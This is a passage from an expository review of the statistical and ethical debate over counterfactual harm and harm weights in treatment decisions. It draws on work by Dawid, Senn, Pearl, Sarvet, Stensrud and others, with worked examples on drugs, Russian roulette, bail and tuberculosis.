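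Dawid and colleagues also show which step is most worth checking. In a row of 121 dominoes, each domino has a 99.5% chance of falling if the one before it falls and a 0.5% chance otherwise. Someone knocked over the first domino, and the last one fell. The probability that the first caused the last to fall is between 0.46 and 1. The lower end is below 0.50, which is too low to hold the first domino responsible at a 50% threshold. Finding that the second domino fell barely changes the lower end, but finding that the middle one fell raises it to just over 0.50. If either were still standing, the lower end would be 0. The midpoint of the original interval, 0.73, exceeds the threshold without any of these checks.

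Most drugs probably affect an outcome in more than one way. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2016), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, allow the drug to act directly as well as through the intermediate step. When nobody knows whether that step occurred in the claimant, the lower bound is the same as from the trial alone, but the new upper bound can be lower or higher than the trial's. In one of their examples, it is 0.81 when the trial alone gives 1. In another, it is 0.95 when the trial alone gives 0.88, so an analyst should calculate both and use the smaller.

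## The dispute over whether unobservable benefit and harm should guide treatment

A doctor who uses a harm weight above 1 will sometimes withhold a treatment that raises the recovery rate. Mueller and Pearl think doctors and patients can have good reasons to weigh harm this way. Dawid and Senn think nobody should, and expect the approach to harm patients if doctors adopt it.

The two sides mean different things by "harm", which Sarvet and Stensrud call counterfactual harm and interventionist harm. Counterfactual harm happens when a patient does worse with a treatment than the same patient would have done without it. The probability of harm measures this. Interventionist harm happens when a doctor gives a patient a treatment that worsens the average outcome among people who share the patient's known characteristics. A trial can reveal interventionist harm, but nobody can observe counterfactual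 harm in an individual. A drug that saves 10% of people and kills a different 10% does counterfactual harm to one person in ten, but no interventionist harm unless the doctor knows something that helps to tell the two groups apart.

### The case for counting deaths that treatment causes

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of treated patients recover:

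| Response type | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.10 |
| Recovers either way | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Their harm-penalised utility subtracts an extra amount for each person harmed, which is equivalent to a harm weight above 1. At a weight of 2, treatment 1 scores 0.30 and treatment 2 scores 0.20.

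Most people probably share this preference, but it depends on knowing how the treatments work. In a trial against no treatment, each would show 80% recovery with treatment and 50% without, so the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. A doctor who relied on midpoints would use 0.10 for both treatments and score them equally, although 0.10 is correct only for treatment 2.

If doctors can distinguish deaths by poisoning from deaths by the disease, they don't need response types to prefer treatment 1. They can consider death by poisoning a separate, worse outcome, which a trial can count. The trial would count 20 such deaths in 100 rather than 10, because half of the patients whom treatment 2 poisons would otherwise have died of the disease.

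Mueller and Pearl argue from patients' preferences, such as those of people with mild pain who would take a painkiller that has no effect on survival but refuse the double-edged one. Yet a patient has a 90% chance of surviving with either drug or neither, so someone who cares only about staying alive and free of pain has as much reason to take one as the other. To refuse the double-edged drug, a patient has to mind dying from a drug more than dying from the disease.

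Some people seem to care about what would have happened otherwise. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so assigning each sum a fixed value can't explain both choices. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that regret can explain them if people also consider what the other gamble would have paid. Evidence about how people choose between sums of money doesn't show that doctors should choose treatments the same way.

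Mueller and Pearl also point out that patients have beliefs about how the drug would affect them. Someone whose relative took it and recovered may feel safe from it, while someone whose cousin died after taking it may not. If the first person is right that the drug cannot kill her, then among people like her everyone survives with the drug and about 89% survive without it, so the average effect also favours taking it. Dawid and Senn could accept that choice if there were evidence about people with the same family history. Knowing that a drug saves some people and kills others is still useful because it gives researchers a reason to look for such evidence.

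### The cost in recoveries

Dawid and Senn object that the approach leads to more deaths. Suppose the drug in Mueller and Pearl's example is available to 100 men whose own treatment preferences are unknown. If all of them take it, 49 survive, and the drug kills 21 who would have lived without it. If none take it, those 21 survive and the 49 die. If harm is weighted three times as heavily as benefit, the 21 count as 63, which is more than 49, so the doctor withholds the drug and the recovery rate is 21% instead of 49%. (Dawid and Senn's text swaps the probabilities of benefit and harm at one point, but the correct figures lead to the same decision.) They find it difficult to see how anyone could regard this as ethical.

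Li and Pearl's suggestion to use midpoints doesn't help, because it replaces the unknown probability but keeps the weight. In Dawid and Senn's own drug example, a doctor who used midpoints and a weight of 6 would again accept a recovery rate of 21% when 49% was available.

Sarvet and Stensrud generalise the point. Choosing treatments by a harm weight amounts to minimising deaths subject to extra limits on who may be helped and harmed, and extra limits can never reduce the minimum number of deaths. They write that "in general, more people will die" when policymakers choose this way.

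A supporter of harm weights can accept all of this and reply that some deaths are worse than others, but we can then ask for whom they are worse. A man in the example who wants to live has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so his interest in surviving gives him no reason to refuse it. The extra weight has to come from his dislike of dying by treatment, which he may not have, or from the doctor's sense of responsibility for the deaths that treatment causes. If the doctor withholds the drug because of that sense of responsibility, patients have a lower chance of surviving.

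Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that the maxim "first, do no harm", as understood in modern medicine, justifies the extra weight the doctor gives to harm. They cite Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of medical ethics, in which the duty to avoid harm also covers imposing risks of harm, judged by a standard of due care. When trials find a new treatment no worse than an old one, a doctor who prescribes it normally meets that standard, even though it may kill some patients whom the old one would have saved. This is good evidence that medicine doesn't forbid counterfactual harm, but weaker evidence that doctors give such harm no extra weight, because the same doctor might still prefer a treatment known to harm nobody.

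Patients almost never learn their response type, even after treatment, so no one could audit a policy that gave up recoveries to avoid counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud object to governments imposing such a policy on people who don't believe that response types exist. Dawid and Senn go further and argue that a patient's two potential outcomes are real only if the future is already fixed. The dispute doesn't depend on that claim, since benefit and harm can also be defined when chance affects outcomes, though they would still be hard to check.

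### Both definitions detect harm in the same cases

Mueller and Pearl replied that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning because it can reveal harm that a comparison of averages misses. In the trial, the drug raised men's survival by 28 percentage points, and only the bounds on response types seem to show that it kills 21% of them.

In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the comparison was uneven, because Mueller and Pearl used the survey for the bounds but not for the averages. Combining the survey with the trial also gives the average effect among choosers and among avoiders. Sarvet and Stensrud code death as 1, so a positive effect in their results means that treatment raises the death rate, the reverse of the sign for recovery. These are the smallest values that the men's data allow:

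| | Trial alone | Trial and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0 | 0.21 |
| Rise in death rate, all men | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Rise in death rate, choosers | −1 | −0.70 |
| Rise in death rate, avoiders | −1 | 0.70 |

With the survey, both methods detect harm, and the averages also show that it falls on the avoiders.

This agreement holds in general. In any group, the smallest possible share harmed is the increase in the death rate under treatment, or zero if the rate does not increase. With both the trial and the survey, the smallest possible share harmed in the whole population is the sum of these minimums for choosers and avoiders, each weighted by the group's size. The sum is above zero exactly when treatment raises the death rate in at least one group. For the men it is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Like the bounds, this result assumes that the trial and the survey describe the same population.

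With a binary outcome and these data, one can therefore detect that a treatment harms somebody without using response types. Mueller and Pearl had compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider indispensable even for studying real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have long looked for proofs that avoid imaginary numbers, and they offer their own result in the same spirit.

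The detection result does not settle how much harm should count. Dawid and Senn's drug raises recovery by about 13 points among people who choose it and 63 points among people who avoid it, so neither method detects harm, although the drug may harm up to 12% of people. Someone who looks only at averages would treat everyone, but the detection result does not help someone with a harm weight of 4 decide whether to treat.

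Sarvet and Stensrud prove that if the data fix the probability of harm at an exact value above zero, then in each choice group either no one is helped or no one is harmed. A doctor who knows which group a man belongs to will therefore make the same decision whatever weight they give to harm. The dispute over the men's 49% and 21% matters only if the doctor can't find out the patient's group, for example because he is unconscious.

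### Russian roulette and the role of chance

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) test harm weights on a case where the right answer is obvious. A player must fire one of two guns at himself after spinning the cylinder. Each gun holds one bullet, but one has six chambers and the other seven. Suppose the six-chamber gun is the current practice and the results of the two spins are independent. Of every 42 players, 30 would live with either gun and one would die with either. Switching to the seven-chamber gun would save six and kill five.

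At a harm weight of 2, the score for switching is 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, which implies that the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Any weight above 1.2 gives the same answer, which no one would accept.

Gelman and Mikhaeil attribute the mistake to treating the result of a spin as a fixed feature of the player. They propose assigning each player a probability of survival with each gun and comparing the probabilities. Switching guns raises every player's probability from 5/6 to 6/7, so by this measure it harms nobody and the weight on harm never applies.

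Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a fatal snakebite. The current antidote works for everyone except the one-sixth of people with a certain genetic condition. A new one works for everyone except the one-seventh with a different, unrelated condition. Everyone must be given the same antidote. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but here switching takes a working cure away from particular people. They think a doctor could reasonably apply a harm weight in this case and keep the current antidote.

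Many cases fall between the guns and the snakebite. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Whether each customer would leave under either option is fixed, but those who leave don't differ in any relevant way from those who stay. Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat this case like the guns, because their test is whether the people harmed differ from others in a way that matters to the reason for having a harm weight.

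That makes the harm weight harder to apply to real drugs. The earlier patient has a 60% probability of recovery with treatment and 30% without it, which gives a benefit of 0.42 and a harm of 0.12 if the two outcomes are independent. On those figures, a doctor who gives harm a weight of 4 would not treat her. On Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal, treatment doubles her probability of recovery and does her no harm. Trial and survey data don't show how much of a recovery is due to chance, so a doctor would have to decide how to count chance as well as how heavily to weigh harm.

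*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid, also drops the assumption that everything is determined in advance. But it keeps independent potential outcomes, and under that approach the 0.12 still holds.

Koch and colleagues defend harm weights against Gelman and Mikhaeil's charge that utilities which depend on unrealised outcomes break the axioms of classical decision theory, such as the rule that preferences must not be circular. They prove that the axioms hold if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of what happens, including what would have happened under the other option. So someone who keeps the six-chamber gun for this reason is not contradicting himself. The proof doesn't make the choice any more sensible, and Koch and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think statisticians should leave the choice of utilities to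 the people who make the decisions.

They also apply the roulette figures to a bail hearing. About 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest with cash bail, and about 83% would if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who dislikes harm done by the state might release them, and that no longer looks absurd. But the judge could also release them because the burden of bail outweighs a 2.4-point reduction in rearrest, without considering what would have happened to each person. The example shows that release can be reasonable, but not whether response types are needed to explain why.

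Koch and colleagues' criticism of Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is stronger. A harm weight defined for outcomes of 0 or 1 can be extended to probabilities in many ways. Two formulas that give the same result whenever the outcome is certain can give different answers about the guns, one favouring seven chambers and the other six. Koch and colleagues add that with two options, the extended score usually gives the same decisions as an ordinary utility, so the harm weight has no effect. This is true if the calculation uses one pair of probabilities for the whole population. But in Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of headache patients, different kinds of patient have different chances, and a weight can still matter for those whose chances fall.

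### The tuberculosis cycle

*Counterfactual Harm* (December 2025) raised a different problem, which appears when there are three treatments and more than two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) had AI-guided medical advice in mind, because an algorithm that must "do no harm" needs a definition of harm that ranks treatments consistently.

Their invented patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The six possible results, from worst to best, are death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

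| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | death, 1/6 | still latent, 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | extensively resistant, 1/2 | cured with side effects, 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant, 5/6 | cured without side effects, 1/6 |

One trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. The antibiotics cure half of patients, who do better than they could have done untreated. Patients left with extensively resistant disease do better only if they would otherwise have died. Strong antibiotics therefore help between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest. A second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones, and the share of patients who do better on the weak ones is again between 1/2 and 2/3.

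A hospital that switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would, mostly by turning a latent infection into a resistant one. By the same rule, the hospital would then go back to no treatment.

The cycle appears at every value in the intervals, except for ties at the ends, where patients who would do worst on one treatment always do best on the other. Partial identification therefore doesn't cause the cycle, and using midpoints as estimates wouldn't remove it.

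Sawant and Stensrud explain the cycle by the fact that the rule counts people and ignores how much each of them gains or loses. Escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Their alternative is to give each result a score and compare average scores, which always produces a consistent ranking. The ranking then depends on the scores:

| Scores, worst to best result | None | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
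| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Sawant and Stensrud show that these scores can be chosen to rank the three treatments in any order. The interventionist approach therefore also requires a value judgment, although anyone can check the resulting averages.

The cycle is a good argument against ranking treatments by the probability of harm in pairwise comparisons, but not against every use of that probability. If patients either recover or don't, and the harm weight is at least 1, a switch is worthwhile only when it helps more people than it harms. Each switch then raises the recovery rate, so no series of switches can return to its starting point. The objection doesn't apply to any of the decisions about Dawid and Senn's drug. Even in the tuberculosis example, the cycle disappears at a harm weight above 2,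 because the hospital would never make the first switch.

Koch and colleagues reply that a doctor with three treatments available should compare all three together. Suppose each treatment's score is the average number of the other two that it beats, and the outcomes are independent. No treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the ranking is consistent. But strong antibiotics beat no treatment when those are the only two options, and lose to it when weak antibiotics are added. Koch and colleagues accept that such preferences can depend on what else is available. Minimax regret has the same defect, and people who object to the defect there will also object to it here.

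Richens and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring every treatment against one fixed default and counting the size of each loss. If the default is no treatment, the harm weight is 2 and the scores are those in the middle row of the table, strong antibiotics score 0.83 to 1.17 higher than no treatment and weak antibiotics score 0 to 0.17 higher, and this order holds throughout the intervals.

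The result depends on the default, however. With scores of 1 to 6, all three treatments have the same average, and at any harm weight above 1 the default ranks first, whichever treatment it is, because switching away from it always harms someone. Two hospitals with the same patients and evidence would therefore each keep their current practice, even if one gives weak antibiotics and the other gives nothing.
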